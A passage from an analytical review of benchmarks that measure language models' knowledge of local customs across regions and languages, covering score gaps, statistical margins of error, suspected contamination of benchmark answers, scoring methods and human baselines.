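BLEnD preserves the most information about how people voted. Its top answers average only 3.16 votes, so requiring four of five people to agree would remove many of its questions. For the question about street food, this rule would keep the Mexican version, where all five people named tacos, but would mark quesadillas wrong despite their three votes. It would drop the northern Nigerian version, where the top answer had three votes. Anyone who finds BLEnD's scoring too lenient can rescore the models from the published votes. CulturalBench's answer key, by contrast, marks an option only as true or false, whether four people chose it or five.

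In the last benchmark in the table, *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agreement is instead about whether a social norm is universal or specific to a culture. Researchers collected the norms and labelled each one. The ban on torture is universal, for example, while the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice belongs to Chinese dining. Three annotators reviewed each label, and the team kept a norm if at least two confirmed its label. This left 3,323 of 4,345 candidates.

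Requiring support from two out of three reviewers is a much looser rule than requiring four out of five. A label that half of all reviewers would support passes 50% of the time under the looser rule and 19% under the stricter one. But the votes in the published record were unanimous for 93.0% of the universal norms and for at least 98.6% of the specific ones in every part of the world.

Agreement may have been this high partly because the reviewers were confirming a label that somebody had already proposed. When two people labelled 100 of the norms from scratch, their agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample was balanced between the two labels, so they agreed on about 89 norms. Three people who agreed with each other that often would be unanimous on only about 84% of norms. The two may have known less about each culture than the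 original reviewers, which could explain part of the difference. Another explanation, which Munir and colleagues draw from their review, is that people tend to confirm a machine's plausible suggestion rather than make the effort to dispute it. People might do the same with a colleague's suggestion.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single label for a culture can hide variation among its members, and they cite majority voting as one safeguard. Voting can catch a label that most reviewers think is wrong, but it can't recover the variation, because members who differ from the majority are outvoted.

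## How large are the gaps between regions, and are they closing?

In 2024, language models answered an average of 79.22% of BLEnD's short-answer questions correctly for the United States and 12.18% for Ethiopia. Chance differences in which five people supplied the answers can't explain a gap that large. It is harder to tell how much the gap has changed since then. By 2026, one system scored almost 100% on the original questions for both countries, but it probably had access to the answers.

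### The first measurements

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models in the main language of each place. Scores fell steeply from the best-represented places to the least.

| Place | Language of the questions | Average score of the 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 79.22% |
| Spain | Spanish | 69.08% |
| Iran | Persian | 50.78% |
| North Korea | Korean | 41.92% |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa | 21.18% |
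| Ethiopia | Amharic | 12.18% |

Some of the 16 models were probably trained on very little Hausa or Amharic, which lowers the averages at the bottom of the table. Even GPT-4, the best of them, had a gap of up to 57.34 percentage points between regions.

GPT-4 also scored 31.63 points lower for North Korea than for South Korea. Both sets of questions were in Korean, so a poor command of the language can't explain the gap. The difference between Spain and Mexico, which also share a language, was only 4.35 points. Some of the Korean gap may come from the answer key, since the North Korean annotators were partly describing the country from memory, but the scarcity of text about daily life there is more likely to be the main cause.

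Models did worse on food and holidays than on work and education. Myung and colleagues attribute this to food and leisure being more subjective. In INDICA, the regions of India also agreed least on food and festivals, so a model that has learned one region's habits can seldom apply them to another.

CulturalBench found a smaller gap using questions in English. In the Hard version, models scored 57.9% for North America and 37.8% for the Middle East. The paper's abstract and main text differ on which region is weakest, so the regional figures are a better guide than either. The strict scoring enlarges the gap. If errors are independent, the two scores correspond to about 87% and 78% accuracy on each judgement, a gap of nine points rather than 20.

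The two benchmarks' gaps are not directly comparable. BLEnD compares single places, while CulturalBench's regional averages can hide much lower scores for one country than for its neighbours. CulturalBench's writers also chose their own questions, and those for the Middle East may have been harder. Models' weak Arabic or Persian can't explain the lower scores there, because every CulturalBench question was in English.

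### How much of a gap can come from chance?

CulturalBench's 1,696 questions cover 45 countries and regions, an average of about 38 each. With so few questions, a country's score depends a good deal on which ones happened to be included. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a country with 35 questions and a score of 50%, this gives

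1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 35) ≈ 0.17, or 17 percentage points.

On a very large number of similar questions, the model might score anywhere from 33% to 67%. The margin of error for the difference between two such countries is larger, at about 23 points either way. Averaging the scores of many models doesn't reduce these margins much, because they all answer the same 35 questions.

Rankings of countries are especially unreliable. Suppose a model knew all 45 countries equally well and would score 50% on each with unlimited questions. With only 35 questions per country, chance alone would typically produce a lowest score of about 31% and a highest of about 69%.

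Grouping countries into regions reduces the problem only if each region has enough questions. CulturalBench's smaller public release has 27 questions about the United States and Canada combined, so a score of 58% for North America would be uncertain by about 19 points either way. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because a set of unusually hard questions about Peru lowers every model's score there.

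BLEnD has 500 questions for each place, which reduces the margin of error to at most 4.4 points. The gap between the United States and Ethiopia is many times larger, but GPT-4's 4.35-point gap between Spain and Mexico could be due to chance. These margins don't account for mistakes in the answer key or the possibility that five other annotators would have given different answers.

### The new places in 2026

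The most useful recent results come from the locales that Ousidhoum and colleagues added to BLEnD for SemEval-2026 Task 7, because models had less chance to learn the answers beforehand. The organisers tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a simple prompt for one short answer. They compared it with the competing teams' systems, some of which searched for information or combined several models. The table shows some of the short-answer scores for GPT-4.1 and king001, the top-ranked team.

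| Place and language | GPT-4.1 | king001 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, English | 85.2% | 82.2% |
| Singapore, Mandarin | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| France, French | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| Australia, English | 72.0% | 71.4% |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Singapore, Tamil | 65.2% | 51.0% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6% | 60.4% |
| Bulgaria, Bulgarian | 60.2% | 57.8% |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 56.4% |
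| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 48.8% |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6% | 36.0% |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2% | 32.0% |
| Average of all 31 sets | 59.5% | 59.5% |

GPT-4.1's scores range over 54 points, from Singapore in English to Morocco in Arabic. Some of the low scores are for Western regions. The model did worse on questions in Irish and Basque than on questions in Egyptian Arabic, though it did better on Ireland when the questions were in English (60.0%).

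Some of the largest differences are again between places that share a language. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4% for Saudi Arabia, close to its score for Egypt and about twice its score for Morocco. Its Tamil score was 26.6 points higher for Singapore than for Sri Lanka. Spoken Arabic varies considerably between Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Morocco, so language may explain some of the difference. But Morocco and Sri Lanka also had the two lowest scores when the questions were in English.

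The best team only equalled GPT-4.1 on average, even though its system used a newer OpenAI model and looked up information about each region. It scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4.1 in Basque and eight higher in Irish, but 14 lower on Tamil questions about Singapore. The extra information helped in some places but made almost no difference for Morocco.

On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.69% and the top team, GUIR, averaged 94.81%. But GPT-4.1 scored 99.23% for Bulgaria and only 84.90% for Morocco. A difference in percentage points can understate inequality when one score is close to the maximum. Here the gap is 14 points, but the model's error rate was nearly 20 times as high on the Moroccan questions.

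The multiple-choice format can also change which countries appear to be behind. GPT-4.1 scored higher for Australia than for Bulgaria on short answers, but nine points lower on multiple choice, at 90.25%. The wrong options come from other countries, and Australian habits are probably harder than Bulgarian ones to tell apart from British or American habits. A country may therefore get a low multiple-choice score because it resembles others in the benchmark, even if the model knows it well.

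### How contamination can make a gap disappear

BLEnD's original questions and answers have been public since 2024. The SemEval task barred teams from training their systems on this data, but the teams relied on commercial models whose full training data is known only to the companies. Team king001 scored 100% for China and more than 93% for every other original locale. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspected contamination and thought it plausible that developers had trained Gemini and GPT-5 on the earlier data, so they reported the new locales separately as the main results.

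Comparing scores on the original and new locales supports their suspicion. The short-answer averages for the original locales are calculated from the published scores for each place.

| System | Format | Original locales | New locales |
|---|---|---|---|
| king001 | short answer | 98.6% | 59.5% |
| K-NLPers | short answer | 56.4% | 55.1% |
| GUIR | short answer | 56.6% | 54.4% |
| GUIR | multiple choice | 98.5% | 94.8% |
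| GPT-4.1 | multiple choice | 87.9% | 92.7% |

K-NLPers and GUIR scored only slightly lower on the short-answer questions for the new locales than on the original ones, so difficulty can't explain why king001's score fell by 39 points. In ten of the 14 original places with questions in both English and the local language, king001 scored exactly the same in both. In the new locales, its two scores often differed widely. For Morocco, it scored 32.0% in Arabic and 47.8% in English.

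A system that gets a perfect score on BLEnD has very likely seen the answers. The benchmark's annotators often disagreed with each other, so even a well-informed person from China would almost certainly miss some of the 500 answers for China.

The source of the answers is less clear. *king001 at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Jin, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches large collections of text about each region and passes relevant extracts to an OpenAI model, gpt-5.2-chat. The organisers suggest that the model may have learned BLEnD's answers in training. The collections may also have contained BLEnD's public files, perhaps without the team knowing, and the scores would look the same in either case.

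Search alone doesn't usually produce such results. Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, also used a region-aware search system, which scored about 85% on the original multiple-choice questions for the United States and 55% on those for Ethiopia. Another team, CultRAG, found that search improved its results for Ethiopia and Japan but sometimes lowered them for the United States and the United Kingdom. This would narrow the gap, though partly by lowering scores for countries where the system already did well.

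Jin and colleagues present king001's overall score of 78.77% as evidence of accuracy across cultures. That figure averages the system's scores on 30 original sets (98.6%) and 31 new ones (59.5%). It is far from both, and the overall score alone doesn't show how much of it probably came from known answers.

The evidence of contamination is weaker for GUIR's multiple-choice results. Its lead over GPT-4.1 was nearly 11 points on the original locales and about two on the new ones, which is what contamination would produce. But GUIR also corrected answers that were inconsistent across locales. Because the same questions recur many times in BLEnD, this may have helped more in some locales than in others, even without access to the correct answers.

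Contamination can narrow the gaps between regions as well as raise scores. If a model already answers 80% of a region's questions correctly, it can gain at most 20 points there from memorised answers, but if it answers 35% correctly, it can gain up to 65. Scores for the places it knows least about therefore improve the most, as they would if the model had really learned about them. king001's gap between the United States and Ethiopia was 1.8 points on the original questions, while its gap between Singapore in English and Morocco in Arabic, among the new locales, was 50 points.

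Scores on BLEnD's original answers are weak evidence that regional gaps have closed if the model was trained after those answers were released, because it may have learned from them. The new locales are a better test for now, but the organisers have published those data too, so later models may also learn from them.

### Most languages near the top, a few far behind

*Global PIQA* covers many more languages than BLEnD, and its results look better for most of them. At least one model scored 90% or more in all but six of the 131 language varieties on the translated questions, which avoid local customs, and in all but 12 of 136 on the questions that people wrote freely in their own languages.

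Scores can be very low in those exceptions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, got all the translated questions right in English but only 32% in Ekpeye, a gap of 68 points. Ekpeye was also the weakest language for GPT-5.4, with a gap of 71 points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a gap of 79. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the models showed little ability in Ekpeye. The size of the gap therefore reflects one language much more than a general difference between Africa and Europe.

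Regional averages show that the problem extends beyond Ekpeye. Gemma 4 31B, the highest-scoring downloadable model, averaged 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for those of sub-Saharan Africa. It averaged 91.0% for high-resource languages and 75.0% for low-resource ones. The leading commercial models scored higher but showed the same pattern. These averages are for the translated questions, so most of the gap concerns language and reasoning.

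The freely written questions come closer to everyday local knowledge. The best scores were 59% for Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan, 63% for Meitei Manipuri and 70% for Sundanese. Guessing would score about 50%. With 100 questions, the Burushaski score has a margin of error of almost ten points, so the best model may have been guessing in that language.

Low model scores may also come from problems with the questions. People who answered the freely written questions without seeing the answer key got between 91% and 100% right, averaging about 95%. These 15 people covered 12 language varieties, including Slovenian, Tamil and Mandarin, but none of the languages in which models did worst. A human score for Burushaski would show how many of the points that models missed a local person could have earned.

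Judging by the same human scores, the top models seem to have little room left to improve. In May 2026, the *Global PIQA* leaderboard on the website LLM Stats listed Gemini 3 Pro at 93.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 92.8% and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 89.8%. Newer models may score higher, but the average would hardly change if Ekpeye or Burushaski improved. A gain of 50 points in one of 136 languages would raise it by less than 0.4 points.

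### Do models know their developers' home countries better?

BLEnD's results suggest that a country with a large AI developer has an advantage. Qwen1.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored highest of all the models on questions about China in Chinese. HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, did about as well as GPT-4 on Korean questions and beat it on those about North Korea. Myung and colleagues attribute these results to training data with more local content.

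CulturalBench offers some evidence against a home advantage. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the French company Mistral's model on European questions and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model on questions about China. But a model can have a home advantage without being the best on its own country, as long as it trails by less there than elsewhere. If DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-4o by 15 points elsewhere and by five on China, it would still have benefited from its origins.

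Language may explain much of the disagreement, because BLEnD's results came from questions in Chinese and Korean, while CulturalBench is entirely in English. The SemEval organisers tested a later Alibaba model, Qwen3, alongside GPT-4.1, which allows a rough check.

| Short-answer questions | Qwen3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| China, in Chinese | 76.0% | 74.2% |
| China, in English | 65.0% | 68.8% |
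| Singapore, in Chinese | 73.8% | 80.8% |
| Taiwan, in Chinese | 57.0% | 63.4% |
| Greece, in Greek | 59.2% | 69.4% |
| Greece, in English | 56.8% | 64.2% |

Qwen3 usually trailed GPT-4.1, but it was slightly ahead on China when the questions were in Chinese. When they were in English, it trailed by 3.8 points on China, about the same as on the United Kingdom (4.0). This fits both earlier findings, because the home advantage appears in the local language and largely disappears in English.

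Strength in Chinese doesn't by itself explain Qwen3's lead on China, since it was well behind on Singapore and Taiwan. That suggests it had learned more about mainland China in particular. But China is one of BLEnD's original places, while Singapore and Taiwan are new, so Qwen3 may instead have been trained on some of the answers for China. Its lead over GPT-4.1 there is also only nine questions out of 500, too few to establish that it is the better model for China.

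### Have the gaps narrowed since 2024?

The original BLEnD questions can still be used to compare models over time, as long as the models show no sign of having memorised them. GPT-4.1 seems to be one such model, since it did better on Egypt, a new locale, than on Algeria in Arabic, an original one, where it scored 58.6%. It scored 80.2% for the United States, 35.4% for Ethiopia in Amharic and 32.4% for northern Nigeria in Hausa. The gap between the United States and northern Nigeria is 47.8 points, about ten less than GPT-4's largest gap in 2024. The tests used different prompts, so this is only modest evidence of progress.

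Other models show less progress, or none. Qwen3 scored 78.4% for the United States and 10.2% for northern Nigeria in Hausa, a gap of 68.2 points, which is larger than any GPT-4 had in 2024. People who use cheap, downloadable models may therefore see much less improvement than those with access to the strongest commercial systems.

Combining models may help more. K-NLPers had a general model, a model for the continent and a model for the country (or a similar culture) answer separately and then revise each other's answers. The team scored 75.6% for the United States and 50.6% for Ethiopia in Amharic, a gap of 25 points. The gap narrowed partly because the American score was lower, but the team's Amharic score was still 15 points higher than GPT-4.1's. The team's averages for the original and new locales are almost equal, so contamination is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The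 method helped less for northern Nigeria, where the team scored 40.8% in Hausa.

The new BLEnD locales provide a baseline for later comparisons but can't show a trend yet, because they have no scores from 2024. OpenAI's IndQA does track models over time, but its questions differ between languages, so the results don't show whether the weaker languages are catching up.

These figures all come from models older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. The newer models may have narrowed the gaps further, particularly in languages where GPT-4.1 was weak. To show that the gaps had narrowed, developers would have to report scores by region on questions the models had not seen. A higher average would not be enough, because it could come entirely from regions where earlier models already did well.

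## Do low scores mean missing knowledge, weak language skills or bad scoring?

GPT-4.1 got only 31.2% of the Moroccan questions right in Arabic. It may never have learned about the habits in question, or it may have learned about them but have trouble with the Arabic. The scoring program may also have rejected good answers because of their wording. Researchers can partly separate these causes by asking the same questions in English, giving the model documents to read, or having local people re-mark its answers.

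### Local language or English?

Myung and colleagues put BLEnD's short-answer questions to 16 models in both English and the local language. On average, the models scored higher in the local language when it was well resourced, like Spanish or Chinese. They scored higher in English than in Azerbaijani, Sundanese or Amharic. Scores for North Korea were poor in both languages and only slightly better in Korean, so the choice of language makes little difference when a model has limited knowledge of the place.

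The 2026 results that Ousidhoum and colleagues published for GPT-4.1 mostly fit this pattern. They cover 13 new places with questions in both languages.

| Place and local language | Local language | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% | −19.0 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% | −12.2 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% | −8.8 |
| Ecuador, Spanish | 53.2% | 61.2% | −8.0 |
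| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% | −7.6 |
| Sweden, Swedish | 61.6% | 59.0% | +2.6 |
| Bulgaria, Bulgarian | 60.2% | 57.0% | +3.2 |
| Philippines, Tagalog | 64.4% | 61.2% | +3.2 |
| Taiwan, Mandarin | 63.4% | 57.4% | +6.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% | +6.4 |
| Saudi Arabia, Arabic | 61.4% | 54.4% | +7.0 |
| France, French | 78.6% | 67.4% | +11.2 |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% | +12.4 |

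GPT-4.1 has evidently learned about many Irish habits that it fails to report in Irish. Results from LocuPrompt, another SemEval team, also suggest that language can be the obstacle. The team had models answer in English, then translated the answers. It scored 54.6% in Basque, 8.6 points more than GPT-4.1 and slightly more than its own English score of 53.0%.

The same method gave 29.2% for Taiwan in Mandarin, compared with 51.2% in English. Many of the translations may have been accurate but different from the words Taiwanese annotators used. Each language has its own list of accepted words, so a difference between two languages' scores can come partly from the scoring. A French dish may have one usual name in French but several possible English translations, which would lower the English score.

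Ecuador is the clearest exception to the pattern, because Spanish is a well-resourced language. Qwen3 and the three top-ranked teams all scored 3.6 to 11.2 points higher on Ecuador in Spanish than in English. GPT-4.1's weak Spanish result therefore probably reflects how it worded its answers more than its command of Spanish.

The English scores also show roughly how much of each regional gap language can explain. GPT-4.1 scored 72.0% on questions about Australia, 31 points higher than on questions about Ireland asked in Irish. Asking about Ireland in English closes 19 of those 31 points. Using English closes only 12 of the 41 points between Australia and Morocco, and nine of the 33 between Australia and Sri Lanka. Weak language skills may be the main problem for Ireland, but they don't explain most of the gap for Morocco or Sri Lanka.

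### Separating language skills from local knowledge

A model may read English better than Greek but still have learned more about Greece from Greek text than from English text. These effects work in opposite directions, and a raw score shows only their combined result. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *The Masked Advantage*, using 79 models and 13 languages.

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, each in English and in the local language. General questions need no local knowledge, so a lower score in the local language should reflect weaker language skills. Questions about the local culture depend on both language and knowledge. If switching to the local language lowers a model's score less on the cultural questions than on the general ones, they conclude that the local language gives the model better access to local knowledge.

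The raw percentages can't simply be subtracted, because one set may be harder than the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. A program looks for the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers. Each question keeps the same difficulty in both languages, while each model gets a separate ability for each set of questions in each language. The knowledge gap is then

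knowledge gap = (local − English ability on cultural questions) − (local − English ability on general questions)

A positive result favours the local language. The table groups the languages from the least to the best resourced.

| Languages | Local minus English, general questions | Local minus English, cultural questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
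| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

If a model answers half of a set of questions correctly in English, a loss of 1.22 units would reduce its score to 23% in Telugu or Nepali, but a loss of 0.27 units would reduce it only to 43%. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language pairs. Even without the correction, closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash answered most cultural questions better in the local language.

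The design probably exaggerates the advantage. The general questions come from a translated English test, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions from the local language into English. Translation errors would lower local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the cultural ones. Both effects increase the knowledge gap. Native speakers rejected poor translations of the cultural questions, but some errors may remain.

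The formula also ignores guessing. Suppose a model knows 80% of the general answers in English and 60% in Nepali, and guesses the rest from four options. It will score 85% and 70%, a loss of about 0.9 units. If the cultural questions are harder, an equal language handicap might reduce what it knows from 30% to 14%. With guessing, it would score about 47% and 35%, a loss of only 0.5 units. The formula would then give a knowledge gap of 0.4, even though using Nepali did not help the model recall local facts. Guessing can't explain why the strongest models score higher in the local language than in English, so at least part of the advantage is likely to be real.

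Zhang and colleagues infer that weaker scores in a local language come largely from poor language skills rather than missing knowledge. But their method compares two ways of accessing a model's knowledge, and can't detect when a fact is missing in both languages. Most of the cultural questions come from regional exams and similar tests, so the result applies more directly to history or law than to party etiquette.

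### What do the wrong answers contain?

BLEnD's multiple-choice questions are all in English, and scoring them only requires checking which option the model picked. Models still do worst on largely the same places as on its short-answer questions. Poor skill in the local language and failed word matching can't explain that result, so models must know less about those places.

Myung and colleagues also had people classify GPT-4 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong. They describe a sample of 120, which, judging by their percentages, seems to mean 120 answers per place rather than 120 in total. For Ethiopia, 48.33% of the answers were stereotypical. Most stereotypical answers were about food or festivals. GPT-4 often answered different questions about food in West Java with "seblak", a famous local dish. It associated the dish with the region, which can be enough to pick the right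 option in a multiple-choice question, but it failed to identify what people eat on a particular occasion.

Most of the wrong answers about North Korea described South Korea. For Azerbaijan, GPT-4 often answered from the viewpoint of other countries in the Caucasus, and it made up a famous Azerbaijani basketball player. In these cases, the model seems to have lacked the knowledge and used details from a neighboring country or invented an answer.

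Other errors suggest different causes. GPT-4 sometimes answered Azerbaijani questions in Turkish. In the North Korean sample, 18.33% of the answers used words that only South Koreans use, so the program may have rejected some of them for vocabulary alone. The program also gave no credit to some answers that the reviewers judged partly correct, especially those for Azerbaijan, North Korea, northern Nigeria and Ethiopia.

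Even a stereotypical answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. A model may answer an Amharic question with a famous Ethiopian dish because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it understood little more than the word for "food". A stronger test would repeat the failed questions in English and count how many of the stereotypical answers disappear.

### Does looking things up help?

If a model lacks a fact, giving it a document with that fact should help. CultRAG's mixed results are consistent with this. Search helped on questions about Ethiopia and Japan, but the model probably already knew most British and American habits, so documents could add little on those and may have distracted it. The CultRAG paper suggests searching only when the model is unsure of its answer.

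*CORAL* (2026) gives more detailed results for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. In one version, a much larger model directed the search through several document collections.

| Questions | Without documents | With CORAL's search |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, English | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| BLEnD, Chinese | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| BLEnD, Korean | 65.9% | 70.0% |
| BLEnD, Arabic | 63.8% | 70.4% |
| BLEnD, Sundanese | 62.6% | 71.7% |
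| BLEnD, Amharic | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| BLEnD, Hausa | 53.0% | 51.8% |
| CLIcK, Korean | 59.0% | 73.9% |

Search helped most in languages where the model had middling scores. It slightly lowered the scores for English and Chinese, where the model was already strong, and did not raise them for Amharic and Hausa, where it was weakest. The collections may have contained little about daily life in Ethiopia and northern Nigeria, or the small model may have been unable to use the search results.

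Results on the two Korean tests suggest why documents only partly help. Search raised scores by 15 points on CLIcK, which draws on exams and a textbook, but by only four on BLEnD's Korean questions. Facts that appear in exams are easy to find in documents, but people write less about what everyone does, so a search system often lacks the same facts as the model.

### A test in well-resourced languages

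In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 downloadable models on quiz questions that people had written for other people. They used 3,300 questions in six European languages and another 5,340 in French only. Each question has four options, and the one the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Because the languages are well resourced and scoring doesn't depend on matching the wording of an answer, a low score is better evidence of missing knowledge here than in BLEnD.

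The models did best on history and geography and much worse on music, films, famous people and news, where 18 of the 30 scored below 50%. All 30 correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly answered one about what appears on the pin that the heroine of *The Hunger Games* receives. Popular culture and custom differ, but both include things that many people know and that reference works cover unevenly.

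Language still made some difference. The models averaged 51% in English and French but 45% in Dutch on the same questions. Scores could vary much more by subject. In French, Ministral 8B scored 27 points lower on music than on history.

Mosolova and Seddah also gave five French speakers questions from the six topics that were easiest for the models and the six that were hardest. The models scored higher than the people on the easy topics but lower on the hard ones. People's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores on the hard topics were close to the 25% expected from guessing, whatever the level.

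That contrast is less striking than it looks, because Mosolova and Seddah chose the hard topics based on the models' poor results. If a model averages about 25% on a topic, its scores at each level are likely to be near 25% too. The five people were also colleagues at the researchers' institute, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the French public would do. The comparison still shows that educated people could answer many questions on which the models were guessing.

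The researchers then looked for the topics in the training text of OLMo 3, one of the few models whose training data is open to search. About 21% of the topics had keywords that appeared fewer than 100,000 times in some six trillion tokens (words and word fragments), and the rest were more common. But a singer's name can appear a million times without the fact needed to answer a question about that singer, so these counts can't show whether the training text contained the answer and the model failed to learn it.

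They also found only 214 mentions of the quiz site in FineWeb2, a very large collection of web text. This makes contamination less likely, although copies of the questions could appear elsewhere without the site's name.

### How many right answers does string matching miss?

BLEnD's scoring program reduces words to a base form before comparing them, which is difficult in Persian. The word for bread has a formal and an informal spelling, writers may join or separate parts of a word, and numbers can appear in Persian digits, Arabic digits or words. A model can give the right dinner time but lose the point because the annotators wrote it differently.

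When Team GUIR had people re-score its system's Persian answers, the score was 18 percentage points higher than the one from the scoring program. Ousidhoum and colleagues report this result and acknowledge that scoring short answers remains an unsolved problem.

In 2024, models scored 28 points lower on average for Iran than for the United States. If scoring errors had lowered their results by 18 points in Persian and not at all in English, those errors would account for nearly two-thirds of the gap. The true share is probably smaller, because English matching must miss some answers too. An 18-point error would still leave most of the 67-point gap between the United States and Ethiopia unexplained, although the program may handle Amharic less well than Persian.

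A more tolerant method compares meanings using embeddings. The croissant example from Ousidhoum and colleagues is a good argument against this, because questions often test the exact difference between two similar foods.

In *TARAZ*, Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tried both similarity scoring and a model judge on BLEnD's Persian questions. The judge, GPT-5, decided whether each reply matched any of the annotators' answers in meaning.

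| Model | Exact matching | GPT-5 as judge | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79.4% | 81.6% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73.2% | 71.9% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.6% | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.3% | 31.1% | 73.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 25.0% | 23.5% | 72.0% |

Three people also marked 70 of GPT-5's answers. Similarity scoring agreed with the majority on 95.1% of them, while the judge agreed with the majority on 82.4%. When the judge disagreed with people, it was usually too strict. It rejected nine answers that they accepted and accepted three that they rejected. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that similarity scoring is better.

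This test was too easy to establish that, because more than 85% of the people's marks were positive. A program that accepted every answer would also have agreed with them most of the time. The main risk of similarity scoring is that it accepts wrong answers, and testing for that requires a sample with many of them. Phi-4's results suggest that it does accept wrong answers, because its score is about 25% under both exact matching and the judge but nearly triple that under similarity scoring.

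The scores in *TARAZ* for its two other datasets probably contain a mistake. The similarity score is exactly five percentage points above the judge's score for all 15 models on one dataset and for 14 of them on the other. Two separate scoring methods would not differ so uniformly. The BLEnD results don't show this pattern, but they need an independent check.

A model judge can recognise an informal spelling or a differently written time without treating all breakfast foods as the same answer. It can also read a whole reply and notice if a model has guessed by listing ten dishes. But its marks may change with its instructions, and researchers who use a commercial model may be unable to repeat the test once the company withdraws that model. The judge may also miss distinctions that matter locally. Researchers can reduce these risks by having local people mark a sample of answers from each language,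 as long as the sample includes plenty of wrong answers from weaker models.

### What would another local person score?

A score of 60% is hard to judge without knowing what a local person would get from the same scoring program. BLEnD's main results compare models only with one another, and the SemEval organisers used GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 as reference points. Testing a new group of residents would provide a proper human baseline.

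BLEnD's published votes allow a rough estimate of how native annotators would score if each took the test in turn and the other four supplied the answer key. An annotator would earn the point only for an answer with at least two votes, their own and someone else's. All five Azerbaijanis would earn the point on the street food question, four of the five Spaniards would on indoor sports, and none of the Greeks would on family weekends.

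The top answer received an average of 3.16 votes out of five, which suggests that a sixth local person would score around 63% from top answers alone. Less popular answers would raise that score and questions the person couldn't answer would lower it, so it might be anywhere from 55% to 85%. If so, the models' average of 79.22% for the United States in 2024 may already have been about as good as an American's, and a score near 100% would be better than almost any resident could achieve.

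The human score probably also varies between places. On average, the top answer gets 3.50 of five annotators' votes (70%) in South Korea and 2.78 (56%) in northern Nigeria. A model that knew each place as well as its residents do might therefore still score about 14 points lower for northern Nigeria than for South Korea. That difference is substantial but far smaller than most models' gaps between northern Nigeria and the best-represented places.

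At least one Persian test, *PerCul* (2025), has a human baseline. It uses multiple-choice questions about short stories set in Iranian daily life, and ordinary people scored 11.3 percentage points above the best closed model and 21.3 above the best downloadable one. For a similar baseline, BLEnD would need new people in each place to answer in their own words. Their answers would also help measure the scoring problem, because any sensible answer the program rejected would show a gap in its word lists.

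## Does a model that knows a custom also act on it?

A developer who wants an assistant for users in Vietnam might choose the model that scores highest on questions about Vietnamese customs, assuming that it will also act on that knowledge, for example by not recommending a gift that would offend. Benchmarks such as BLEnD can't confirm this, because their questions make it clear that a custom is relevant, while a user's request for gift ideas doesn't.

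Several research groups have tested whether a model that knows a custom also acts on it. They found that models often fail to use what they know, although some of the tests measure something other than behavior.

### What a list of facts leaves out

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) objects to fact-based tests on the basis of sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people express who they are through speech and behaviour. On this view, what a habit means depends on who is using it, with whom and why. For example, some Asian American high school students adopt a "foreign" way of speaking, which a student may use to be understood by immigrant parents or to make fun of someone at school. A model could correctly identify which group speaks this way and still mistake mockery for an effort to be understood.

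Zhou and colleagues distinguish coverage from competence. Coverage is how many cultures a system knows about and in how much detail. Competence is the ability to adapt to a culture and to tell when adapting is appropriate. Speakers of a regional dialect, for instance, may want a model to understand their dialect but not reply in it. Adding countries or questions to a benchmark improves only its coverage. In 57 papers on culture and language models, limited coverage was the shortcoming researchers admitted most often, in 40% of the papers.

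A model is much more likely to violate a custom it doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues' own examples support this. They want shopping agents that don't buy food forbidden by a user's religion and image generators that show the local currency, and both tasks depend on facts. An agent could ask about the user's diet before ordering, but it can't ask about every possible custom. The objection is therefore stronger against treating a knowledge score as a measure of conduct than against collecting the facts at all.

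### Does respect rise with knowledge?

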